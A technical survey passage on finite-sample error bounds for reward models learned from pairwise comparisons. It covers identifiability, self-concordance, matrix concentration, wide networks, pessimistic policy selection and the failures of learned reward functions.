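In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose with the share they replaced. The random values are close to coin flips, so they weaken the signal without reversing it. When 80% of the comparisons are replaced, a pair with a true win rate of 90% has an average labeled win rate of 58%. The result supports the general claim that ambiguous labels reduce accuracy, but it can't confirm the exponents.

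Developers can influence the margin through how they collect data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses preference data built by selecting among $N$ sampled answers, and finds that the gaps in the reward defined by these data grow linearly with $N$. Larger gaps make the best answer easier to identify, but they also widen the reward range and reduce $\gamma$. If the largest reward difference rises from 1 to 5, the factor $1/\gamma^2$ in the reward bound rises about 870-fold.

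### Numerical ratings instead of comparisons

Part of the looseness that a small $\gamma$ causes in the bounds disappears if people report scores instead of comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies reward learning from noisy numerical ratings, with several answers to each prompt. One method fits the ratings directly, and the other fits the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Both use squared error, so no logistic slope enters the bounds.

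Using differences also weakens the realizability assumption. The true reward may be a function in the class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. A rater who marks every answer to a difficult prompt one point lower adds such a term. For a finite class, the bound for direct fitting then has a floor proportional to how badly the class fits the ratings. The bound for fitting differences has no floor because the prompt term cancels. It grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, as in the argument of Zhan and colleagues, and contains no Hessian.

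More answers per prompt reduce only part of the error, because one term in the bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. A thousand ratings of answers to ten prompts therefore reduce the error less than one pair of answers to each of 500 prompts. For linear classes, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, because taking differences removes the bias from the prompt term but can increase the variance, depending on the features.

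## Combining global consistency with local curvature

The repaired parameter bound holds only in a tiny ball. The bound on reward differences holds in a ball of any size but doesn't determine where $\hat\theta$ is. Applying the reward-difference bound first and then the parameter bound removes the need for a tiny ball. Other standard statistical tools weaken some of the remaining conditions.

### Two steps instead of a small ball

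Chen and colleagues need the small ball only to exclude the upper range of errors, which their quadratic inequality allows however large $n$ becomes. A bound on reward differences can exclude that range too. For any parameters $\theta$, let

$$D(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\eta_i(\theta)-\eta_i(\theta^*)\big)^2}$$

be the root-mean-square change in the reward differences when $\theta$ replaces $\theta^*$. The covering argument limits $D(\hat\theta)$ to some $\varepsilon_n$ that goes to zero. Now assume identifiability: for each distance $r>0$ there is a positive number $s(r)$, the same for every $n$, such that $D(\theta)\ge s(r)$ for every $\theta$ in the ball at least $r$ away from $\theta^*$. In other words, distant parameters give measurably different rewards. As soon as $\varepsilon_n$ drops below $s(r)$, $\hat\theta$ must lie within $r$ of $\theta^*$.

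The second step uses the curvature near $\theta^*$ to sharpen this rough location. Substituting $\|\Delta\|\le r$ into the inequality of Chen and colleagues, with $\lambda = 0$, gives

$$\Big(\gamma-\frac{h_n+\kappa r}{\alpha}\Big)\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\;\le\;a_0 .$$

As before, $a_0$ bounds the noise, $h_n$ bounds the residual-weighted Hessian at $\theta^*$, and $\kappa$ measures how fast the guaranteed curvature falls with distance. With $r=\gamma\alpha/(4\kappa)$, the bracket is at least $\gamma/2$ once $h_n\le\gamma\alpha/4$, so $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le 2a_0/\gamma$, which falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The radius $B$ still affects the constants, but it no longer has to be small.

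In the classical version of this argument, given in Aad van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998), a well-separated optimum gives consistency, and a Taylor expansion around it then gives the rate. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) describes the first step similarly. If the sample loss is close to the expected loss everywhere, extra conditions on the expected loss turn this into a bound on the estimation error. Both steps already hold for comparisons, so combining them requires no new theory.

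In the one-parameter example, with reward $\theta+\theta^2/4$, $\theta^*=0.5$ and $B=1$, the ball is too large for the theorem of Chen and colleagues to apply. At a million comparisons, their inequality allows only errors of at most 0.0233 or at least 0.164. An error of 0.164 corresponds to a change of 0.131 in $\theta$ and therefore of at least 0.16 in $\eta$. The covering argument limits the error in $\eta$ to 0.034, which rules out the upper range, so the error is at most 0.0233. Each bound holds with probability 95%, so both hold with probability at least 90%. Combining the bounds also removes the logarithm from the covering argument's rate. At 100 million comparisons, the covering argument alone gives a bound of about 0.0038, and the combination gives 0.0020.

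Identifiability and coverage are separate conditions. The earlier reward $\theta+2.5\theta^2$ has good coverage but isn't identifiable. The reward $\theta^3$ with $\theta^*=0$ is identifiable when people compare the item with one whose reward is 0, but its gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero, so $\alpha=0$. The estimator still converges, but more slowly, with typical error falling like $n^{-1/6}$ because $\hat\theta$ is the cube root of $\hat\eta$. With a million comparisons, $\hat\eta$ is typically off by 0.002 and $\hat\theta$ by 0.13.

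In a neural network, other weights can give the same reward as $\theta^*$, which breaks identifiability. If these copies of $\theta^*$ are isolated points, centring the ball on the starting weights still works. For example, flipping both signs in a single unit $a\tanh(wx)$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the true weights are $(2,3)$, the copy is at $(-2,-3)$, a distance of 7.2, so the ball can be fairly large without containing both. Another remedy is to measure the error from the nearest copy. Mei and colleagues have a result of this kind for two equally common Gaussian clusters, where the loss has two global minima that differ only in the order of the clusters, and both are close to the true centres. Neither remedy works for ReLU units, because their weights can be rescaled continuously without changing the reward, which makes $\alpha$ zero.

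### Where gradient descent can stop

The two-step argument locates the global minimiser of the loss, but training may not find it. For example, the reward $\theta+\theta^2$ with $\theta^*=0.5$ is identifiable, but gradient descent can get stuck at $-1$. Predicting where training stops requires knowing the shape of the whole loss surface.

Mei and colleagues prove that this shape converges to that of the expected loss, $\bar L$.

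 They assume that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, so for comparisons the pairs must be random too. They also make three assumptions about the loss on a single data point:

- At every $\theta$ in the ball, its gradient is sub-Gaussian with scale $\tau$.
- Its second derivative along any unit direction is sub-exponential with scale $\tau^2$, which allows somewhat heavier tails.
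- Its Hessian changes with $\theta$ at a rate whose average is finite and grows at most polynomially with $d$. The expected Hessian must also be bounded at one point.

If $n\ge Cd\log d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ for each statement,

$$\sup_\theta\|\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla\bar L(\theta)\|\le\tau\sqrt{\frac{Cd\log n}{n}},\qquad \sup_\theta\|\nabla^2L(\theta)-\nabla^2\bar L(\theta)\|\le\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{Cd\log n}{n}}.$$

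The factor $C$ grows only logarithmically with the radius, $\tau$, and $1/\delta$. Because the second bound covers every $\theta$ at once, it holds at $\hat\theta$ even though $\hat\theta$ depends on people's answers.

The theorem isn't about comparisons, but it applies to them if the reward is smooth. The limits that Chen and colleagues already assume are enough. $b_1$ and $b_2$ allow $\tau^2=4b_1^2+6b_2$, and $c_2$ ensures that the last assumption holds.

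A second theorem concerns stationary points, where the gradient is zero. It requires the expected loss to be strongly Morse, which means that its gradient norm exceeds some $\varepsilon$ on the boundary of the ball and that, wherever the norm is at most $\varepsilon$, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some $\rho$ in absolute value. For large enough $n$, the stationary points of the sample loss match those of the expected loss one to one, with minima matched to minima and saddles to saddles. With somewhat more data, the points in each pair are at most $(2\tau/\rho)\sqrt{Cd\log n/n}$ apart.

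The reward $\theta+\theta^2/4$ satisfies this condition with $\varepsilon=\rho=0.15$. Its expected loss has one stationary point, at $\theta^*$, so with enough comparisons the sample loss also has exactly one. The reward $\theta+\theta^2$ also satisfies the condition for small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. Its expected loss has a minimum at $0.5$ and a maximum at $-0.5$. The condition does not exclude the trap at $-1$, which is not a stationary point. The loss still slopes there, and descent stops only because it reaches the edge of the ball. To exclude such traps, the loss must also rise towards the edge.

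The paper's closest worked case is binary classification, where an outcome is 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$. If $x$ is a difference of features, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. Mei and colleagues fit it with squared error instead of the likelihood, which makes the loss non-convex. They assume that the features have mean zero and vary in every direction, and that the true parameter vector is no longer than a third of the radius of the parameter ball. For $n\ge C_1d\log d$, the loss has a single local minimum, gradient descent started near enough to $\theta^*$ converges to it exponentially fast, and the estimation error is at most $C_2\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

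Applying the theorem to nonlinear rewards would still require showing that the expected loss has a benign shape. The strong Morse condition also fails if a continuous family of weights gives the same reward, because the Hessian then has a zero eigenvalue along a curve of minima. The theorem also needs more comparisons than parameters. Mei and colleagues have a version for $d$ much larger than $n$, but it requires sparse true parameters and a gradient that depends on $\theta$ only through a linear function, so it doesn't cover general nonlinear rewards.

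### Treating the Hessian as one matrix

The local step requires only a bound on the residual-weighted Hessian at $\theta^*$ and a limit on how fast this matrix changes nearby, so the Hessian doesn't have to converge everywhere. Chen and colleagues bound each entry separately, which loosens the bound by a factor of $d$ when they combine the entries. Matrix concentration inequalities, which Joel Tropp collected in *User-Friendly Tail Bounds for Sums of Random Matrices* (2012), bound the spectral norm directly.

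At $\theta^*$, each comparison contributes a fixed matrix $\nabla^2\eta_i$ multiplied by a mean-zero residual whose two possible values are 1 apart. The scalar form of Hoeffding's argument applies to each eigenvalue of that matrix, and Tropp's method combines the comparisons. The result is

$$P\big(\|R(\theta^*)\|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2d\exp\Big(-\frac{nt^2}{2b_2^2}\Big),$$

so with probability at least $1-\delta$

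$$\|R(\theta^*)\|\;\le\;b_2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d/\delta)}{n}} .$$

This can replace $h_n$, and $d$ now appears only inside the logarithm. For the reward that sums 42 products of 84 parameters, the matrix bound at $\delta=0.05$ is $4.0/\sqrt n$, compared with $842/\sqrt n$ for the entry-by-entry bound.

Chen and colleagues' four-trajectory simulation shows a smaller gain because it has only two parameters. At 100 comparisons, the norm of $R(\theta^*)$ is typically 0.17, while the entry-by-entry bound is 11 and the matrix bound is 2.7. Using the Hessians at $\theta^*$ instead of the largest Hessian in the ball lowers the matrix bound to about 0.8.

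The change in $R$ away from $\theta^*$ needs no probability. Let $c_3$ limit how fast the reward's Hessian changes with $\theta$, measured in the spectral norm. The product rule then gives

$$\|R(\theta')-R(\theta^*)\|\;\le\;(b_1b_2+2c_3)\,\|\theta'-\theta^*\|,$$

and $\kappa$ becomes $(1+8\gamma)b_1b_2+2c_3$. The factor $d$ disappears here too, though $c_3$ may itself grow with $d$.

These replacements work for comparisons without any new condition on the data, but the number of comparisons required is still large. For the two ranges to separate, $n$ must exceed $576\,d^4b_2^2/b_1^4$. With 84 parameters and $b_2=b_1^2$, this is about 29 billion, down from 20 trillion for the entry-by-entry version. The two-step argument needs a similar number, because its first step must locate $\hat\theta$ to within the small distance $r$. Much of the requirement still comes from $\alpha$.

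### Using the slope at the true parameters

All these bounds still contain $1/\gamma$, because the proofs use the smallest logistic slope in the whole ball. Self-concordance lets the proofs use the slope at $\theta^*$ instead.

A loss is self-concordant, in the sense that matters here, if its second derivative limits the size of its third. The slope of the logistic curve satisfies $\sigma''=\sigma'(1-2\sigma)$, so $|\sigma''|\le\sigma'$. This means that the logarithm of the slope never changes faster than $\eta$ does, and moving $\eta$ by $t$ reduces the slope at most by a factor of $e^{-t}$. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, average this along the path between two reward differences:

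$$\int_0^1\sigma'\big(\eta^*+v(\hat\eta-\eta^*)\big)\,dv\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma'(\eta^*)}{1+|\hat\eta-\eta^*|}.$$

Multiplying the left side by $\hat\eta-\eta^*$ gives the error $e$ in the win probability. If $q=e/\sigma'(\eta^*)$ is below 1, the error in the reward difference is at most $q/(1-q)$.

In the earlier example, people compare a single pair 10,000 times, and the true reward difference is 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed win rate is within 0.0136 of the true probability in at least 95% of cases. The slope of the logistic function at $\eta^*=1$ is 0.197, so $q=0.069$ and the error is at most 0.074, whatever the radius of the ball. The earlier bound was 0.31 for $LB=1$ and 712 for $LB=5$, while the large-sample value is 0.044.

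With many pairs and a linear reward, the gain comes from matching the noise to the curvature. Let $F$ be the Fisher information at $\theta^*$. It is the Hessian of the loss there, and $F/n$ is also the covariance of the gradient. When $F$ is invertible, the expected squared norm of the gradient, measured with $F^{-1}$, is therefore exactly $d/n$. Self-concordance then gives

$$\|\Delta\|_F\;\le\;(1+M)\,\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{F^{-1}},$$

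where $M$ is the largest error in any compared reward difference. Since $M$ never exceeds $4LB$, the exponential factor has become a linear one, and $1+M$ approaches 1 as the estimate improves. The slope constant still influences how many comparisons it takes for $M$ to become small.

Turning the expectation into a high-probability bound takes a different inequality from that of Hsu and colleagues, which uses one noise scale for all residuals and would bring $1/\gamma$ back for lopsided pairs. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, prove an inequality that uses the variance of each residual. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action with features $x$ and receives a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$, and otherwise 0. If $x$ is the difference between two options' features, each round is a comparison with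 a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues cite this work as a source for the informal version of their linear bound.

Faury and colleagues measure regret, the total reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best action. Earlier guarantees after $T$ rounds were of order $(1/\gamma)\,d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. In web advertising, where perhaps one user in a thousand clicks, $1/\gamma$ is about 1,000. Their second algorithm achieves

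$$d\sqrt T\,\log T+\frac1\gamma\,d^2(\log T)^2$$

up to constants, so $1/\gamma$ multiplies only a term that grows much more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The constants still contain the radius of the parameter set, but as a polynomial factor. Outside bandits, Dmitrii Ostrovskii and Francis Bach (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of M-Estimators Using Self-Concordance*, bound the sample size at which logistic regression reaches its large-sample accuracy.

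These results cover linear rewards. For a nonlinear reward, self-concordance still guarantees that, within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$, the logistic slope for a compared pair is at least $\sigma'(\eta_i(\theta^*))\,e^{-2b_1r}$. The matrix bound is still needed to control the residual-weighted Hessian. If the first step has placed $\hat\theta$ close to $\theta^*$ and $F$ is well conditioned, the leading term of the error in the $F$ norm would be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, without the factor $1/\gamma$. This still requires identifiability and coverage.

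### Very wide networks

With fewer comparisons than parameters, $\alpha$ is zero and the local step fails, however tight the concentration inequality is. Linearisation can avoid this problem for very wide networks. *On the Linearity of Large Non-Linear Models* (Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin, 2020) shows that the Hessian of certain networks shrinks as they get wider, while the gradient doesn't.

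A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why:

$$r_\theta(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\tanh(w_jx),$$

where each $a_j$ is fixed at 1 or $-1$ and training adjusts only the $w_j$. Each gradient entry is at most $|x|/\sqrt m$ in size, and there are $m$ of them, so the gradient can be as long as $|x|$ at any width. The Hessian is diagonal, because no two weights interact. Its norm is its largest entry, which is at most $0.77x^2/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 units and $x=1$, $b_2$ is at most 0.0077.

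The floor in the 2023 bound is proportional to $\sqrt{b_2}$, so for a fixed $B$ it falls like $m^{-1/4}$ as the width $m$ grows. Greater width doesn't make the theorem of Chen and colleagues useful, though. The number of parameters grows with $m$, so $\alpha$ falls at least as fast as $1/m$, and even with the matrix bound the permitted radius shrinks like $1/m$. A useful result for wide networks therefore has to avoid $\alpha$.

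In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove such a result for comparisons. In each round, their learner sees a context, such as a user, and a finite list of options. It picks two options and observes which one the person prefers, where preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It scores options with a fully connected ReLU network of width $m$, and its training loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the initial weights. This $\lambda$ affects the fit, unlike the $\lambda$ in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues.

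The penalty keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$. The network is set up to output zero at the start, so every comparison begins with a predicted probability of one half. After $n$ comparisons, the loss at $\theta_0$ is below $n/m$ in their scaling. If training ends with a loss no higher than that, the penalty alone is below $n/m$ and

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\lambda}} .$$

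The distance shrinks as the network gets wider. ReLU networks have no Hessian at their kinks, so Verma and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work on neural bandits instead of a Hessian bound. For fixed depth, the lemma bounds the gap between the network and its linear approximation around $\theta_0$ by a constant times $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\,(n/\lambda)^{4/3}$.

What remains is almost a linear problem, with the gradient at $\theta_0$ as the feature vector. Let $g(x)$ be that gradient for option $x$, and let $V$ be the sum over comparisons of the outer products of gradient differences, divided by $m$, plus $\lambda/\gamma$ on the diagonal. With high probability, the error in the reward difference between any two options $x$ and $x'$ is at most

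$$\Big(\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\tilde d+2\log(1/\delta)}+B\sqrt{\lambda/\gamma}+1\Big)\Big\|\frac{g(x)-g(x')}{\sqrt m}\Big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

plus twice the linearisation gap. In this formula, $B$ limits how far the weights must move, after multiplication by $\sqrt m$, for the linearised network to match the true reward. The last factor is small for options that differ in directions people have often compared. The bound isn't uniformly small, but it holds for every pair in the rounds considered, and $\alpha$ doesn't appear.

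The argument also doesn't assume that a true set of network weights exists. If the network is wide enough and no option's gradient is close to a linear combination of the others', some linear function of the gradients matches the true reward on every option in the finite set. Training doesn't have to find the global minimum either, because the proof only requires that the loss have zero gradient at $\hat\theta$ and be no higher there than at the start of training.

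In place of $d$, the bound has the effective dimension

$$\tilde d=\log\det\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}H'+I\Big),$$

where $H'$ adds up the outer products of gradient differences, again divided by $m$, for all pairs of options in all rounds. It counts directions on a logarithmic scale. If ten eigenvalues of $\gamma H'/\lambda$ equal 1,000 and the rest are zero, $\tilde d$ is 69, even if the network has billions of weights. But if every round adds a new direction of fixed size, $\tilde d$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Verma and colleagues assume that it grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, which makes the average regret per round go to zero.

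That assumption is in tension with another one. The proof needs to represent an arbitrary reward on the options, which requires the matrix of inner products between their gradients to have a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_0>0$. If $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda$ stayed fixed as $T$ grew, $\tilde d$ would grow in proportion to $T$. To satisfy the first assumption, $\lambda_0$ must therefore shrink, and the required width grows like $1/\lambda_0^4$.

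One part of the width condition requires the network width $m$ to be at least a constant times $T^{14}$, multiplied by further factors in the depth, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. With 100 comparisons, $T^{14}$ is $10^{28}$, while the paper's experiments use two hidden layers of width 50. The experiments also depart from the linearised setting, because they recompute the gradient features as the weights change and penalise the size of the weights instead of their distance from $\theta_0$.

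In those experiments, the neural methods had lower regret than three linear baselines on two synthetic rewards, $10\langle\theta,x\rangle^2$ and $\cos(3\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. These results are good evidence for using a network when the reward is nonlinear in the features, but they aren't evidence for the theorem. The theorem also assumes rewards between $-1$ and 1, and the squared reward averages about 5.6.

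Verma and colleagues note that their bound also applies to the reward model in RLHF. The bound still contains the factor $1/\gamma$, though self-concordance might remove it from the leading term, since the linearised problem is a logistic regression. A deeper limitation is that a network in this regime hardly changes its features during training. It behaves like the linear model of Zhu and colleagues with a much longer feature vector, so we can conclude little from the theorem about networks that learn new features from the comparisons.

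## What the bounds imply for the policy and for choosing comparisons

A developer wants a policy that earns high true reward, and wants to know which comparisons to pay for. Chen and colleagues use their bounds for both purposes. Their bound on the policy's loss depends heavily on $\alpha$, the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix, and their collection method picks comparisons that raise $\alpha$.

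### From parameter error to lost reward

Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ when the parameters $\theta$ do the scoring. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $\theta^*$ and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the fitted reward. The true reward that $\hat\pi$ loses is the sum of three differences:

$$J_{\theta^*}(\pi^*)-J_{\theta^*}(\hat\pi)=\big[J_{\theta^*}(\pi^*)-J_{\hat\theta}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\hat\theta}(\pi^*)-J_{\hat\theta}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\hat\theta}(\hat\pi)-J_{\theta^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

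The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted average. Each of the other two averages the gap between true and fitted reward over some trajectories. The reward's gradient is at most $b_1$ long throughout the ball, so this gap is at most $b_1\|\Delta\|$ for every trajectory, including those that nobody has compared. The Euclidean length of $\Delta$ is at most its weighted length divided by $\sqrt{\lambda+\alpha}$, which gives Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues:

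$$J_{\theta^*}(\pi^*)-J_{\theta^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2b_1}{\sqrt{\lambda+\alpha}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}.$$

If policy training stops $\epsilon$ short of the highest fitted reward, the same argument holds with an extra $\epsilon$.

For large $n$, Theorem 1 limits the weighted error to about $a_0(\lambda+\alpha)/(\gamma\alpha)$. The combined bound is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals $2b_1a_0/(\gamma\sqrt\alpha)$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore raises this bound as much as discarding half the comparisons.

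Even with ideal data, this bound is weak. Since $\alpha$ is at most $4b_1^2/d$, the factor $2b_1/\sqrt\alpha$ is at least $\sqrt d$. In the earlier linear example with 100 parameters and $LB=1$, a million comparisons limited the weighted error to 0.11. The factor is at least 10 in that case, so the bound on the policy's loss is at least 1.1, even though no policy in that class can lose more than 2.

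### Why maximising the fitted reward can fail

For a linear reward, the two outer brackets combine into something more informative. Let $\phi_\pi$ be the average features of what policy $\pi$ produces. If $\Sigma$ is invertible,

$$J_{\theta^*}(\pi^*)-J_{\theta^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\langle\Delta,\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\pi^*}\rangle\;\le\;\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\,\|\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

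The last factor is large if either policy relies on features that few comparisons cover. The fitted policy is especially likely to do so, because maximising the fitted reward favours items with overestimated rewards, and the largest overestimates occur where data are scarce.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with four actions, true parameters $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$ and $B=2$. People compare the first action with the second $n-1$ times, and the second with the third only once. The second action's reward is one unit lower than the third's, but it wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, that result is the only evidence about $\theta_1$, so maximum likelihood increases $\theta_1$ until the estimate reaches the edge of the ball.

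| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after the upset, large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fitted policy chooses action 1 and loses a full unit. More comparisons of the first pair don't help, since they don't involve $\theta_1$. The error in $\theta_1$ is about 2.4, but only one of the $n$ comparisons involves $\theta_1$, so the weighted error $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is about $2.4/\sqrt n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

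The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The written proof covers only $n>500$, but the result holds for small $n$ too. Whenever the fitted $\theta_1$ is positive, action 1 beats action 4 and action 2 beats action 3, so the policy must choose action 1 or 2. Working through the possible outcomes shows that the upset almost always makes $\theta_1$ positive and the expected loss is above 0.26 for every $n>1$.

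### Scoring each policy by its worst plausible reward

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is pessimistic maximum likelihood. Like the method of Zhan and colleagues, it scores each policy by its lowest plausible average reward and returns the policy with the best score. The plausible parameters form a confidence set, which contains every parameter vector in the ball whose weighted distance from $\hat\theta$ is at most the error bound, here called $f$. Apart from the effect of the ball's edge, the score is

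$$\langle\hat\theta,\phi_\pi-v\rangle-f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the fitted reward, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. The penalty uses a reference vector $v$, which the designer chooses, because a policy's features may look uncovered even when the data cover their difference from those of a well-known item. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

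With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains $\theta^*$. The chosen policy's true reward, measured relative to $v$, is then at least its score, and its score is at least that of $\pi^*$. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true reward of $\pi^*$ and its score, which is at most

$$2f\,\|\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The bound no longer depends on how well the data cover the chosen policy, so the data need to cover only the best policy, $\pi^*$. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the chosen policy does at least nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

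In the four-action example with $v=0$, the penalty on actions 1 and 2 stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, because $f$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$ while their coverage factor rises like $\sqrt n$. The penalty on action 4 is close to $f$ and goes to zero. The theoretical constants make the method very conservative. With $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, action 4 overtakes the unpenalised action 3 only after about 50 million comparisons, though choosing action 3 until then loses only 0.1 in reward.

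Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the weighted error of maximum likelihood shrank, but the policy based on it did not improve. The loss of the pessimistic policy fell toward zero. They probably used a smaller radius than the proof gives, since the proof's radius would have kept the pessimistic policy at action 3 at every sample size.

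### A floor keeps the confidence set large

Zhu and colleagues note that the same construction works for nonlinear rewards if $f$ comes from their nonlinear bound. That bound has a floor, so beyond some point new comparisons no longer shrink the set.

In the one-parameter example with reward $\theta+\theta^2/4$ and $C=1$, the floor is larger than the weighted distance between any two parameters in the interval, so the set is always the whole interval. The item's lowest reward on that interval is −0.75, which is below the opponent's 0. A pessimistic policy therefore always picks the opponent and loses 0.56 in reward, even after a billion comparisons in which the item usually won.

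A bound that shrinks as comparisons are added fixes this. With the covering-argument bound, the item's worst plausible reward is typically about 0.27 at 10,000 comparisons and 0.53 at a million, so the pessimistic policy picks the item in both cases. Removing the floor therefore changes which action the policy takes without changing the fitted reward.

For large networks, nobody can search the confidence set directly. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including the penalty used in training InstructGPT to keep the policy close to the original model. Their analysis gives a reason to use such penalties but doesn't provide a guarantee for them.

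### A trajectory that no comparison involves

Chen and colleagues argue that pessimism can't help when $\alpha=0$. They use the earlier linear example, in which no comparison involves the fourth trajectory. That trajectory's true reward is 1 and depends only on $\theta_3$, while the other trajectories have rewards of at most 0.

The confidence set therefore contains parameters with $\theta_3$ as negative as the ball allows, about $-\sqrt{B^2-\hat\theta_1^2-\hat\theta_2^2}$. (The paper prints this without the minus sign and with $B$ in place of $B^2$.) The fourth trajectory gets a very low score, so the pessimistic policy never produces it and loses one unit of reward. With a larger ball and a larger true $\theta_3$, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

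This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, which depends on how well the data cover the best policy. With $v=0$, the coverage factor for the fourth trajectory is $1/\sqrt\lambda$, while $f$ is at least $C\sqrt\lambda\,B$. Their product is at least $CB$ for every $\lambda$ and $n$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here. The guarantee still holds for the covered trajectories, and the policy does about as well as the best of them.

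No other method could reliably do better. If the true $\theta_3$ were −1, people would give the same answers, but the fourth trajectory would be the worst choice. A policy that produces it with probability $q$ loses at least $q$ in that case and at least $1-q$ in the original case, so its worst-case loss is at least one half. Lowering this bound requires comparing the fourth trajectory with another one.

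### Low average error and a bad policy

Theorem 3 relies on an error bound for every trajectory. Reward models usually meet only a weaker condition, low average error on data like the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) study when low average error is enough. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below $\epsilon$ leads to a policy whose loss is below a chosen limit.

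Any distribution that gives positive probability to every state and action is safe for small enough $\epsilon$. However, the sufficient limit on $\epsilon$ is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair, and it provably can't be relaxed by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only states and actions that together have probability below $\epsilon$, because a reward model can be perfect everywhere else and still rate that policy highest.

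If there are enough such policies, no distribution is safe. For example, if a chatbot can phrase harmful answers in more than 1,000 distinct styles and $\epsilon=0.001$, some style has probability below $\epsilon$ no matter how the developer divides the training data.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't rule out the problem. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, all other answers have equal fitted reward, and the weight on the Kullback-Leibler penalty is 0.1. An error that puts the harmful answer's fitted reward about 1.4 above the others is then enough to raise its probability to one half. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF, which applies when the reference model gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

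They stress that these are worst-case results. Their definition allows any reward model with low average error, even one that training is unlikely to produce. A parametric class allows fewer such models, because changing the reward of a rare answer may also change the rewards of common ones.

Theorem 3 doesn't avoid the difficulty, because $\alpha$ is also small when some direction in parameter space affects few comparisons. If the direction affects only a fraction $p$ of them, $\alpha$ is at most $4b_1^2p$, so the factor $2b_1/\sqrt\alpha$ is at least $1/\sqrt p$. When $p$ is one in a million, the weighted error must be below 0.001 for the bound on the policy's loss to be below 1.

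### A bound with a computable eigenvalue

Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues replaces the unknown $\theta^*$ in the data matrix with the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. The resulting matrix is $\hat\Sigma$, and its smallest eigenvalue is $\hat\alpha$. Both can be computed from the compared pairs and $\hat\theta$.

Most of the proof carries over, but the bound on the noise doesn't. The earlier argument measured the gradient of the loss in a norm that was fixed before people answered. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ depends on their answers through $\hat\theta$, so the inequality of Hsu and colleagues no longer applies. Chen and colleagues instead bound each entry of the gradient with Hoeffding's inequality and combine the entries:

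$$\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|\;\le\;b_1\sqrt{\frac{8d\log(2d/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda+\hat\alpha}$ gives the quantity that replaces $a_0$. The rest of the theorem, including the small-ball condition, has the same form as Theorem 1. Theorem 4 is the corresponding policy bound, with $\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat\alpha$ in place of $\Sigma$ and $\alpha$.

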